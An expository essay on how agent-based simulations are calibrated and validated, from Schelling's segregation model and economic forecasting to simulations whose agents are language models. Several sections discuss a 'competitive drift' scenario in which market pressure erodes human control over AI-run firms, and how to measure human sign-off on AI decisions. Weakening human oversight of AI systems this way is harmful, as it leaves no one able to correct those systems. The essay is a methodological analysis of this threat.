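Even a correctly programmed model can describe an imaginary city, and the economist Robert Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, defends models like Schelling's as descriptions of imaginary worlds. He finds three claims in Schelling's argument: that segregation occurs, that people commonly prefer not to be heavily outnumbered, and that this preference tends to cause the segregation. Schelling offers informal evidence for the first two and uses the checkerboard to support the third. Sugden regards the checkerboard as an invented world rather than a simplified picture of Chicago, so applying its results to Chicago requires inductive inference. In his view, that inference deserves more confidence the more credible the invented world is as an account of what could have been true.

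Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, notes that this inference depends on some significant similarity between the two worlds. Arnold asks how anyone could tell a credible world from an incredible one without testing it. One answer is to vary the unrealistic assumptions and check whether the result still holds. If segregation appears on boards of many shapes, perhaps it would appear in a real city too. Arnold considers that a dangerous leap, since the real city differs from every board. The dispute over smooth preferences supports him. Researchers had confirmed Schelling's result in many variants of the model, yet Bruch and Mare found a plausible variant, with weak and gradual preferences, in which it does not hold.

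A more modest defense is that a model can explain how something could happen. Grüne-Yanoff, in *The explanatory potential of artificial societies*, argues that such simulations often can't give full explanations, because they haven't been validated or can't be, and considers whether they offer potential explanations instead. A potential explanation is useful for answering a claim that something is impossible. For example, a single run of Schelling's model, without data about any city, refutes the claim that a sharply segregated city must have residents who want sharp segregation.

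Arnold accepts that simulations can serve as thought experiments, but he thinks few address a question that anyone needs answered. His main example is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation. Axelrod invited people to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or cheat. Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both. Axelrod drew general lessons about how cooperation arises and applied them to the First World War, when enemy soldiers on some quiet stretches of the western front tacitly spared one another.

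According to Arnold, each of Axelrod's general conclusions fails in some variant of the game. The results also depend on the exact payoffs, which nobody can measure for soldiers in a trench, and the model can't explain why the truces arose only in some places. Biologists had similar trouble with sticklebacks. In 1987 Manfred Milinski proposed that the fish play Tit for Tat when two of them leave the shoal to inspect a predator. Ten years later, he and a colleague considered it an open question whether the fish were cooperating at all. Meanwhile, modelers kept publishing variants of the game with little reference to actual animals or people.

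Arnold treats Schelling's model as a success by comparison, because researchers can test its assumptions and its results don't change much if they measure tolerance a little inaccurately. He doesn't add that with smooth preferences the outcome reverses between β = 1 and β = 3, where β is the weight people put on like neighbors. If surveys could not tell those values apart, the model would fail his own test. But β is about 11 in the equation that Bruch and Mare fitted to white respondents' answers in a survey of several cities, which van de Rijt and colleagues took from Bruch and Mare's code. Schelling's conclusion therefore passes, as long as people choose homes roughly as they answer surveys.

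Epstein thinks critics ask too much when they demand predictions. He writes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although nobody can predict when the next one will strike. He lists sixteen purposes of modeling other than prediction, including guiding data collection and raising new questions. Arnold replies that any theory can serve those purposes, with or without a simulation. The earthquake example also supports Arnold more than Epstein, because geologists have tested the mechanism by measuring the movement of the plates directly.

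Arnold's harshest conclusion, that most unvalidated simulations are useless, still goes further than his argument supports. A simulation that refutes a belief people actually hold is useful even without validation. His criticism applies fully when a modeler moves from "this could happen" to "this is why it happened" or "this will happen".

### A drift that could happen

A simulation could refute, with one clear counterexample, the belief that humans are bound to stay in control as long as nobody wants to remove them and every AI system does what its owner asks. It would need owners who want to keep control, AI systems that follow instructions, and a measure of control that is separate from the amount of automation. Control would then have to decline anyway because the more careful firms lost out to less careful competitors. The counterexample would also show which conditions the decline depends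 on.

An agent-based model doesn't give the probability of a real-world outcome. If control declines in 90 of 100 simulated industries, that doesn't mean the chance of a decline in the real economy is 90 percent, because the modeler chose the 100 settings. A critic could choose another 100 in which resistance usually succeeds.

Sugden's three claims are also harder to support for AI risk than for segregation. Schelling could point to segregated cities and ask what had caused them, but nobody can yet point to an economy that has escaped human control in the way Critch describes. Even explaining a known pattern with a model is hard, and a model of competitive drift has to support a forecast.

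If human control starts to fall, the cause will be hard to identify because of equifinality, meaning that different processes can produce the same outcome. Suppose an industry has two groups of firms of equal total size. Humans make 90 percent of the decisions in one group and 50 percent in the other, so the average is 70. Under competitive drift, the second group might grow to three-quarters of the industry, which would lower the average to 60 even if no firm changed its methods. The average would also fall to 60 if the groups stayed equal in size and every firm handed over another 10 percent of its decisions because its managers found that convenient. Easing competition would help in the first case but do little in the second.

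Records from individual firms could separate these two cases, but not every case. They would not show whether managers delegate because they fear losing customers or because it is convenient. Telling those motives apart would require the previous section's comparison of similar firms with and without regular human review.

Arnold does accept that a model meant to guide public policy may describe a situation that doesn't exist yet, because policy has to consider possible future causes. His condition is that researchers can test the model's basic assumptions. For competitive drift, the assumption to test first is that firms fall behind competitors if they keep humans in charge.

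## How economists have tied simulations to data

Data could settle whether firms fall behind when they keep humans in charge, and economists have spent decades learning how to tie agent-based models to data. They calibrate a model by setting its parameters so that its inputs or outputs match observed figures, and they validate it by checking whether it represents the real system well enough for its purpose. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) and *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) survey the main procedures.

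All the procedures compare a model with a real economy. Simulations involve chance, so a modeler runs the model hundreds of times and gets a range of histories, but the real economy has only one history. If that history was unusual, a good model will look wrong because its typical run is different. If early accidents can permanently change an economy's path, the modeler also needs the right starting conditions, which may predate any records.

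### Measuring the inputs

The most direct method is to look up the parameters. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria with millions of agents, one for each person and firm in the country. They calculated tax rates from national totals, for example by dividing the income tax that households paid by the income they received. They set unemployment benefits at 55 percent of net pay, as Austrian law does.

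Many important quantities have no official figure. Fagiolo and colleagues give the example of agents' mental models, since nobody can observe how a manager pictures the market. Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner recommend simulating such a parameter across a wide range of values and discarding the settings that conflict with the data. They argue that whatever the remaining versions have in common should also hold in the real system, as long as the model contains no crucial false premise. That condition is demanding, and if every version leaves out something important, the ones that fit the data will all contain the same mistake.

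### Matching the outputs

When modelers can't measure a parameter, they can look for the value that makes the simulation's output resemble the data. In the method of simulated moments, they compare summary statistics ("moments"), such as average growth or how much growth varies from year to year. They look for the parameters θ that minimize

Q(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ [m̄ᵢ(θ) − dᵢ]²

Here dᵢ is statistic i in the real data, m̄ᵢ(θ) is its average over many simulated runs, and wᵢ is the weight the modeler gives it. Modelers often give more weight to statistics that can be estimated precisely from the data.

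The selection model of automated firms, for example, has two unknowns, the competitive advantage of automated firms (s) and the strength of public resistance (r). Suppose automation in some industry has settled at 54 percent, give or take 4 points, and its share grew by 6 percent per period, give or take 1 point, while it was rare. Each figure's weight is 1 divided by the square of its margin.

| s | r | Settled share (%) | Early growth (%) | Q |
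|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 54 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 54 | 20 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 32 | 5 | 31 |

The top row fits best. The middle row matches the settled share equally well, but its early growth is far too fast. If the early figures were less reliable, with a margin of 5 points, Q for the middle row would fall from 196 to 8 while the bottom row stayed at about 30. This judgment about the data would reverse the ranking of the two poor fits without any change in the model.

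A later review, *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017), lists three drawbacks of the method. Modelers can rarely find the minimum with algebra, so they must search for it. Their choice of statistics is arbitrary and can change the answer. Every setting they try requires many runs, which takes too long for a large model. One remedy is to train a machine-learning program to predict what the simulation would do. In a test on a model of economic growth, such a program found more than 80 percent of the settings that produced the desired pattern, using a small fraction of the computation.

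Most agent-based economists use a looser procedure called indirect calibration. They start with a few known regularities, such as the Beveridge curve, which shows that unemployment tends to be low when job vacancies are plentiful. They write rules for simulated workers and firms that are consistent with studies of real ones, run the model across its possible settings, and keep only the settings that reproduce the regularities. They then use the model with those settings to study causes or try out policies.

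That last use is the problematic one. Suppose a model produces the Beveridge curve whether its unions are weak or strong, but its economy grows faster when they are weak. Fagiolo and colleagues ask what this result adds to our understanding of the real economy. It compares two simulated economies that both fit the data, but weakening real unions might not move the real economy from one to the other.

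History-friendly modeling tries to reproduce the history of a single industry. Franco Malerba and colleagues simulated the computer industry's shift from mainframes to personal computers, using company histories and even anecdotes to write the agents' rules. Fagiolo and colleagues object that Malerba's team in practice fitted the model to one company, IBM. It is also hard to know how the industry would have developed if IBM had stayed out of personal computers, since the result might have been much the same. The economist Jerry Silverberg compared the approach to modeling the fall of one particular leaf when the aim should be to explain how leaves fall.

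### What a good fit leaves open

Even simple agent-based models tend to have many parameters, so starting with the simplest possible model does less than one might hope to stop it from fitting any data. With so many parameters, the modeler also can no longer tell which assumption produced which result.

Matching a broad trend is a weak test of a model. In the 1980s Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a model of competing firms that reproduced the long-run paths of output, capital, labor and wages. Conventional growth models, which make very different assumptions about firms, reproduce them too. A stricter test is to require a model to match many regularities at once, as Axtell did with American firms. Fagiolo and colleagues also suggest testing the agents' rules separately in laboratory experiments.

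The available data also reflect existing theory, because statistical offices can't afford to measure everything and theory guides what they choose. For example, governments began collecting national figures on consumption and investment alongside the development of Keynes's theory, which required them. Calibration therefore favors models whose variables are already measured, and economists may be unable to calibrate a new theory until someone collects the data for it.

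By 2017 researchers had stricter tests, including one by Mattia Guerini and Alessio Moneta that compares causes instead of trends. It estimates which economic variables drive which others in the simulation and the real data, then counts the matches. A well-known agent-based model of the whole economy reproduced between 65 and 80 percent of the causal relations in American data from 1959 to 2014. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the score concerns only whether an effect is positive or negative, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

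The 2017 review also uses a scale for how closely models match reality. A level 0 model is a caricature of reality, a level 1 model agrees qualitatively with overall patterns, a level 2 model agrees with them quantitatively, and a level 3 model agrees quantitatively with the behavior of individual agents. Journals in economics and finance generally expect at least level 1. The models of competitive drift described so far are at level 0. According to the review, validation can show that a model is bad but never that it is correct.

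### Moss's dissent

In *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2008), the computer modeler Scott Moss objects to economists' goal of copying the hidden process, which he calls "something of a mystical concept". He argues that a model should instead represent a situation as the people in it understand it, and that those people should judge whether it does.

His example is companion modeling, which a group of French researchers developed for disputes over land and water. Farmers and officials help write the agents' rules, look at the results and say what is wrong. In one project in northern Thailand, the simulated crop mix overlapped by 80 percent with satellite maps, and average yields of rice, soybeans and onions were at least 70 percent accurate. Less realistically, poor households in the model became steadily poorer, which led the researchers and their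 Thai colleagues to reconsider the role of credit. But the researchers thought the best confirmation came when the farmers recognized their own rules.

Moss doesn't think interviews are enough on their own. Two researchers in Seoul interviewed 30 shoppers and grocers from 40 stores about haggling over fresh food, then converted the answers into standard economic formulas. They didn't ask the grocers or shoppers to help design the model or check it afterward.

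Moss also denies that a good fit to the past justifies a forecast. Markets, conflicts and tea sales have long quiet periods and sudden upheavals. People may behave differently after an upheaval, so a model fitted during a quiet period may no longer fit. He thinks models are useful for making policy discussions more precise, but that nobody should expect them to predict.

For competitive drift, his approach could draw on managers for information that company records can't supply. They could explain why they stopped reviewing an AI system's decisions and say whether a simulated manager's reasons resemble their own. But people can understand their own choices without understanding the combined effect. Every household on Schelling's board could state its rule correctly and still be surprised by the segregated map. Even the Thai project used satellite maps to check the overall pattern.

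Participants may also disagree. A manager might say competitors left the company no choice, while a former employee says it wanted to cut costs. Moss would build a model of each account and let the two sides discuss the models. That may help them negotiate, but a government still wouldn't know which account to act on.

### How much the Anasazi households added

Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of an Arizona valley's inhabitants, is based on unusually good data. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) drew on research that reconstructed each year's growing conditions from soil deposits, pollen and climate records from tree rings. Archaeologists had also estimated how many households lived there each year. According to *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, a later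 study of how the simulated households choose their farm plots, the simulation was originally built to test whether the environment could have caused the valley's abandonment.

Each simulated household has five people, needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store maize for two years. It farms within 1,600 meters of its home. Households move when their land fails, split when daughters grow up, and eventually die out.

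In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler one that had no households. The simpler model calculates the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households its harvest could feed each year. Janssen found that the good fit to the archaeological record depended on two parameters that adjust this capacity, and that the households' behavior added "only a modest improvement".

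Calibration changed those two parameters a lot. In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, the harvest multiplier falls from a default of 1 to a best-fitting value of 0.56, and the setting for variation in harvests rises from 0.1 to 0.4. In the north of the valley, a plot with average soil yields 821 kilograms in an ordinary year with the default multiplier, just enough for one household. With the lower multiplier it yields 460, so a plot needs soil about 74 percent better than average to feed a household. Much of the fit therefore came from reducing the harvest until it supported about the right number of people.

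The population mostly followed the harvest, and the details of household behavior mattered little, which seems to favor agent-agnostic explanations. But the harvest did not explain the event of most interest, the departure of the last inhabitants.

Janssen's comparison would also be a good test for a model of competitive drift. The simpler model would leave out competition and assume that every firm automates a task once AI can do it more cheaply than a person. If it tracks automation nearly as well as the full model, the full model's fit is no evidence that competition forced firms to automate.

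### Forecasting the Austrian economy

Forecasting data not used to fit a model is a fairer test of it, because a modeler who has seen the data can keep adjusting the model until it fits. Poledna and colleagues started their Austrian model from the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019. They ran it 500 times from each starting point, up to 12 quarters ahead, and compared the average with what had happened.

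They compared it with several standard models. An autoregression predicts a variable from its own recent value, here the previous quarter's. A vector autoregression (VAR) uses the recent values of several variables, and an error-correction model adds the long-run relationships between them. A DSGE model, which central banks often use, assumes that households and firms plan rationally for the future and that random shocks disturb the economy. The table shows each model's typical error for Austrian GDP, calculated from the published comparisons.

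| GDP forecast error (%) | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

Forecasting 12 quarters ahead, the agent-based model had an error 49 percent smaller than the VAR's, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because a decade contains only about three separate 12-quarter stretches. The autoregression, which contains no firms, banks or households, did about as well as the agent-based model, and the error-correction model did better than both. Poledna and colleagues say that their model can compete with standard ones, which is a fair description of its roughly equal performance on GDP.

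They also used revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Some of the detailed statistics come out four or five years late, so forecasting in real time would have been harder.

The main advantage of the agent-based model is that it can divide a forecast among industries and track the money that passes between them. Its accuracy varied widely by industry. Its 12-quarter error was 10 percent smaller than a VAR's for construction, but 3.7 times as large for real estate. Poledna and colleagues expected the model to forecast real estate poorly, because national accounts include estimated rents that it doesn't explain.

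Giving the model the actual future path of exports, imports and government spending cut its 12-quarter error for GDP from about 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Much of the original error therefore came from events outside the model. A model of competitive drift would have a similar weakness, since it would need forecasts of how capable and how cheap AI will become.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets and other features to the Austrian approach. It describes a general shift from models that reproduce broad patterns to models that make numerical forecasts, some of them as good as or better than those of standard models. This is progress for a method that economists used to dismiss as unable to forecast. But the autoregression, which has no agents, forecast just as accurately, so accurate forecasts don't confirm the rules inside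 an agent-based model.

### The data that competitive drift would need

A comparable test of competitive drift would need data on which firms adopt AI, which firms survive, and how often humans still make or approve decisions.

Adoption is the easiest to measure, since researchers can ask firms whether they use AI. But a company that uses it to draft emails and one that lets it set prices would both answer yes. Researchers would have to ask about particular decisions and survey the same firms repeatedly for years.

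Statistical offices already record when firms open and close, and the Austrian model uses such data. To study survival, researchers would need to link those records to the adoption survey and separate failures from takeovers. They would also need to account for management quality, because well-run firms may adopt AI early and also survive longer for other reasons.

Human sign-off is the hardest to measure. National accounts record what firms sell and pay, but not who approved a price or a loan. Company logs could show how many AI recommendations a manager accepted, and how quickly. An acceptance rate of 99 percent could mean the system is excellent or the manager has stopped reading the recommendations. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is wrong and checking whether the manager catches it.

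Until someone collects such figures, modelers will be tempted to calibrate to adoption alone because only adoption data are available. Doing so would repeat the mistake of treating automation as a loss of control.

### Fitting a process that has no precedent

Even excellent data on the early years of automation might not be enough to predict how it ends. The selection model has two versions of public resistance, one that keeps growing and one that fades as the industry stops needing people. They lead to very different endings, but they are hard to tell apart while automation is rare, and both would pass almost any forecasting test in those years.

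People may also change their behavior as conditions change, so that relationships estimated from past data no longer hold. Robert Lucas raised this problem in the 1970s against the forecasting models of the time, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Agent-based models can partly avoid it by simulating decisions directly, but only if the agents' rules still apply under the new conditions.

Poledna and colleagues applied their model to the lockdowns of 2020. Their simulations suggested that Austria's recovery could take several years, and they report that the results were close to those of the country's main forecasting institutions. Although the lockdowns were unprecedented, they affected firms and households whose spending, taxes and debts the model already described. Competitive drift would replace many of the decision-makers themselves, and past data on human managers may be of little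 use in predicting how the systems that take over from them would behave.

An industry that automated its decisions early, such as electronic trading, might offer a partial precedent. Economists could use a history-friendly model to test whether firms with more human review lost ground there. The model would have the same limitation as the IBM model, and trading may be a special case because speed matters so much.

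Windrum and colleagues mention a more practical standard suggested by one of their referees. Modelers keep every version that fits the available data and check whether all of them give the same answer to a particular policy question. The two versions of public resistance give different answers about whether automation will stop on its own. In both, however, a 10 percent levy on automated capacity would reverse it, as long as automated firms' growth advantage is below about 11 percent. To decide on this levy, a government would need to know how much faster automated firms grow, but not how the public will respond.

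## Language models as simulated people

In most of the models described so far, someone wrote down how each agent decides. In a generative agent-based model, a large language model makes the agents' decisions instead. A modeler who doesn't know when a manager would stop reviewing an AI system's work could describe the manager in plain English and leave the choice to the language model. The modeler then has to find out whether real managers would choose the same way.

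### From a rule to a prompt

In a version of Schelling's model that uses a language model, the modeler writes a persona for each household, such as a retired teacher who has lived on the street for twenty years and would like some neighbors from her own group. The program also keeps a memory of what has happened to the household and selects the entries relevant to the current turn. It then writes a prompt containing the persona, those entries, a description of the eight surrounding squares and a list of permitted actions. The language model responds with one of these actions, such as moving to a particular empty square. Ordinary code carries out the move, updates the board and adds the event to the memories of nearby households, whose next prompts describe the new situation.

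Larooij and Törnberg (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that researchers write agents' personas by hand, generate them with AI or take them from real data. Many agents also have a planning module, which lets them act on earlier plans. The method spread quickly after a 2023 paper on such agents in an artificial world resembling the video game The Sims.

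*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced only a small part of Schelling's rule with a language model. On a 20-by-20 grid with about 320 households, one household used the model to classify each neighbor as similar or different and count them. Neighbors from one group sent it the message "Sky is beautiful" and those from the other sent "Fire is beautiful". The prompt told the household that it liked only blue, or only red. Ordinary code then moved the household if fewer than 70 percent of its neighbors were similar.

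Blando and colleagues first tested four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5. The model with 0.8 billion parameters got even simple messages wrong, and the one with 2 billion got stuck when it had to classify three neighbors at once. The models with 4 and 9 billion passed every test. In the full simulation, the share of contented households rose from about 65 percent to almost 100, as it did without a language model. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds with the language model and 2 seconds without it.

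The matching result is weak evidence that language models can replace the rule. Only one household, about 0.3 percent of the population, used a language model, and the margin of error on the share of contented households was up to 5 percentage points. That share would probably have looked the same even if the household had misjudged every neighbor. Giving all 320 households a language model would be a better test, but a single run of 60 steps would take about 40 hours if decisions were made one at a time at 7.3 seconds each.

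*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make every household's decisions. When the prompt contained only the numbers that Schelling's rule uses, the simulation followed the same course as the rule, and every household was content by step 12. When the prompt described the neighborhood in words and mentioned moving costs and patience, households waited longer to move but reached the same fully segregated pattern at step 18.

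In the same study, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules in nine other classic agent-based models with language models. They scored each run by how closely its results matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 as a perfect match. The rule-based runs themselves averaged 0.911, below 1 because of chance variation, and runs with the three language models averaged between 0.885 and 0.900. The agreement is close, but when a prompt contains little beyond a rule's inputs, it mainly shows that a language model can work out what the rule would do.

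### Chicago with census data

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a real city, Chicago. They represented its 2.7 million residents with 19,235 agents of 241 types, which differed in race, income, family and kind of neighborhood. The agents started in the city's 781 census tracts as recorded in the 2010 census, except that the researchers moved 15 percent of households to random places. In each of 15 steps, the researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to determine whether households were satisfied and, if not, where they should go, based on race, housing costs, schools, safety, transit, social ties and jobs. A full run took about 275,000 calls to the model.

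The random moves made the city less segregated, and the simulated households then partly restored the old pattern. The table gives the index of dissimilarity, averaged over five runs.

| Groups compared | After the random moves | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| Asian and white | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

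Most households never left their 2010 positions, so this is a test of recovery and can't show how Chicago became segregated. The recovery was incomplete. About half of the gap between black and white households remained at the end, when moves per step had fallen from about 1,050 to 250.

Simple rules did about as well as the language model on some measures. When Schelling households wanted half their neighbors to be like themselves and chose the best tract available, the black–white index came to 0.788. A rule that weighed the same factors as the language model produced an index of 0.839, almost exactly the census figure, but it separated Asian and white households too much. No rule came close on all three comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues count in the language model's favor.

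Some of that success came from what the researchers supplied. They limited how many households of each race could move and how many could enter a tract. Without the mobility limits, the simulation overshot the census figures. They also gave each type of household an ideal share of neighbors from its own group, drawn from published research. Zhang and colleagues write that the differences between groups' preferences arose "without any hand-coded preference rule", which is true only in the sense that no rule set how the language model weighed the numbers it received.

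Race strongly affected the outcome. In a smaller area of 218 tracts, the black–white index rose by 0.110 with the normal prompt and fell by 0.033 when the prompt left out race. Shuffling the tracts' other features, such as schools and safety, still left about 60 percent of the recovery.

### Discovering segregation or repeating it

Language models' training data almost certainly includes text about Schelling's checkerboard and about Chicago. DeepSeek-V3 came out more than a decade after the 2010 census, so it may have learned where the city's racial groups live. The prompt without race doesn't establish whether the model used that knowledge, because it removes both a household's reason to care about race and a cue that could help the model reproduce the real map.

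One safeguard is to predict something that happened after the language model's training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues report a three-month check of this kind for their forecasts of American consumer confidence, but a study that aims to match the 2010 census can't use this safeguard.

Researchers have argued about the same problem in a simpler setting, the naming game. Two agents meet at random, each picks a word, and they earn a reward if the words match. Ashery and colleagues found that populations of language-model agents settled on a shared word without central direction. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team accepted that contamination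 is an important concern but denied that it rules out real collective dynamics. They pointed to their finding of collective bias, in which a population comes to favor one option although its members individually do not.

The reply is right in principle, and the same reasoning applies to Schelling's board. A language model playing a household is shown only the squares around it, so it can't reproduce a segregated map from memory. Its knowledge of Schelling can affect the map only through individual moves, for instance if it leaves because households in Schelling's example usually do.

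Changing the rules so that segregation is no longer the expected result would help to detect this. When Schelling's households had both an upper and a lower limit on like neighbors, the clusters disappeared, and in Bruch and Mare's simulated city, weak and gradual preferences left the population mixed. If language-model households segregate even under those conditions, they are probably repeating what they have read. If they stay mixed, they are responding to the preferences in their prompts. Experimenters could also disguise the game by replacing race with an unfamiliar distinction, as Blando and colleagues did with sky and fire.

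*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents turn a short request into a working simulation. The system runs the simulation, compares the results with the trends specified in its own design document, and revises the code or settings until the trends look plausible, usually for no more than ten rounds. When it was asked to simulate Schelling's segregation, the index of dissimilarity rose from 0.29 to 0.74. This is useful evidence that AI can build a familiar model without much help, but it adds nothing to the evidence about segregation, because the system revises each simulation to match the expected result.

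### How researchers check their simulated people

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers had validated generative agent-based models. They began with the papers in five earlier surveys, followed up the references, and added a database search on March 27, 2025. They kept 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact and represent human behavior, and excluded those about completing tasks or producing survey answers. The journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, appeared in the January 2026 issue of *Artificial Intelligence Review*.

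Of the 35 papers, 15 used only subjective validation, and 22 used subjective methods alone as their main check. Some researchers judged the agents' believability themselves, while others paid online workers to do it or used another language model. Many noted that their results resembled a known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Comparisons with human data were stricter and often showed differences between the agents and people. In one simulation of Reddit, for example, the agents copied other users' likes and dislikes more strongly than people do.

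Even a careful comparison between simulated and real people can test the wrong thing. A simulation of a social network usually exists to show how the network's design affects what users do to one another. Yet researchers often check whether the posts read like real ones, although when and how users react is more relevant. A simulated company could have the same problem if its managers wrote convincing memos but handed over decisions far earlier than real managers would.

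Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make agent-based models harder to validate than written rules did. A researcher can see that a Schelling household moved because fewer than a third of its neighbors were like it, but can't trace a language model's decision through billions of parameters. Language models may also rely on stereotypes of the groups they are supposed to represent, or have an agent remember events that never happened. The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers need many runs, but each run is expensive. Most of the 35 papers relied on a single run, and none adequately tested how sensitive its results were to the settings.

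*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) raises another concern, that language-model agents may be too similar. This could change a result completely. In the earlier example of 100 workers with protest thresholds from 0 to 99, all eventually protest. If every worker instead had the average threshold, about 50, nobody would protest.

According to Larooij and Törnberg, modelers have traditionally made their work convincing either by matching it carefully to data or by keeping it simple enough for readers to see why the result occurs. Language models make both harder. They could still be useful for studying how people respond to stories and named institutions. Simple rules leave out these responses, and Jedlička's argument about public reactions to AI depends on them.

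### One persona in three formats

A detail that social scientists would consider unimportant can change the result of a generative simulation. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing.

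Ye and colleagues wrote the persona of a strategic player who wanted to maximize its payoff as a plain paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. gpt-5.2 agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The largest difference between formats was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2. A small difference doesn't necessarily indicate better judgment, because a language model that defected in almost every round would also show one.

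Other changes mattered less. Describing the same game in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented the history of play had little effect. Researchers would have trouble predicting which of these details they could safely ignore.

Sensitivity to prompt format could spoil a substitution test. Suppose the firms in one simulated market receive their instructions in a paragraph and those in another receive them in a table. If human control falls in only one market, the experimenter might attribute the fall to the market's structure when the layout of the instructions caused it. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by using every format in every market and treating any result that depends on the format as an effect of the prompt.

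Ye and colleagues propose a robustness audit, a systematic check of whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation. It has three levels:

- **Agent:** which language model makes the decisions, and how the simulation represents personas, beliefs and memories.
- **Interaction:** who meets whom, what they can see and do, and how any intervention reaches them.
- **System:** the network or institutions around the agents, and the size and makeup of the population.

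The audit also covers changes that should make no difference, such as rewording a prompt or reordering its instructions.

Some changes in a simulation's result are legitimate. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. When agents with similar views were slightly more likely to be connected at the start, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46 to 54 percent. A real network might well behave that way, so a claim about echo chambers would have to specify the kind of network. But if turning a paragraph into a table reverses a result, the result depends on how someone built the simulation.

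The stronger a claim, the more thorough the audit it needs. A researcher who says only that human control *could* fall in some simulated market should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or language model. To say that competition *causes* the fall, the researcher would also have to vary the personas, memories, market rules and measure of control. Advice that a particular levy would prevent the fall needs the most thorough audit, because a government might act on it. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything, and ask researchers to list what they left untested.

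A robust result can still be false. Agents that repeated a memorized outcome, for example, might do so in every format and pass the audit easily. Ye and colleagues see the audit as a test of whether a result is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality.

### Simulating people and studying AI agents

A language model that stands in for households, voters or managers should be judged by how closely it resembles people. When the claim is about AI agents themselves, the model is close to the real subject, and a choice that no human would make may be what the researcher wants to study. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that groups of AI agents deserve study in their own right. They would call such a group a society only if its members have their own objectives, share rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over time,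 and they think no existing system fully meets these conditions.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) uses a variant of Schelling's model in this second way. It places 225 language-model agents in nine blocks with room for 50 each. An agent's satisfaction depends only on how full its block is, and peaks at 1 when the block is half full. If ρ is the share of places taken, satisfaction is 2ρ up to one-half and 1.5 − ρ above it, so agents are more satisfied in a block that is over half full than in one that is under half full by the same amount.

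Because of that asymmetry, an agent can gain from a move that lowers the agents' total satisfaction. Suppose one block has 30 agents, each with a satisfaction of 0.90, and another has 20, each with 0.80. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88. But the move makes the fuller block more crowded and the other emptier, so the total for the two blocks falls from 43.0 to 41.7. With 25 agents in each block, the total would be 50.

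Li and colleagues told the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's. Populations of o3-mini agents reached 86 percent of the highest possible total, while Gemini-2.5-pro and two DeepSeek models reached 100 percent. A public message board raised o1-mini's result from 86 to 93 percent but hardly helped o3-mini. In this setting, replacing the agents changed the outcome.

Li and colleagues conclude that some language models are inherently altruistic. However, the prompt asked all the models to think about the group, so the differences between them may come partly from how they interpreted that instruction. The experiment also lacked the kind of competition Critch describes, since no agent lost its place for being generous.

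Even when the agents in a simulation are real AI systems, the researcher still invents the market, the stakes and the institutions, and nobody loses real money in a simulated bankruptcy. A company that deployed the same language model would give it particular tools, permissions and supervision, any of which might change what it does.

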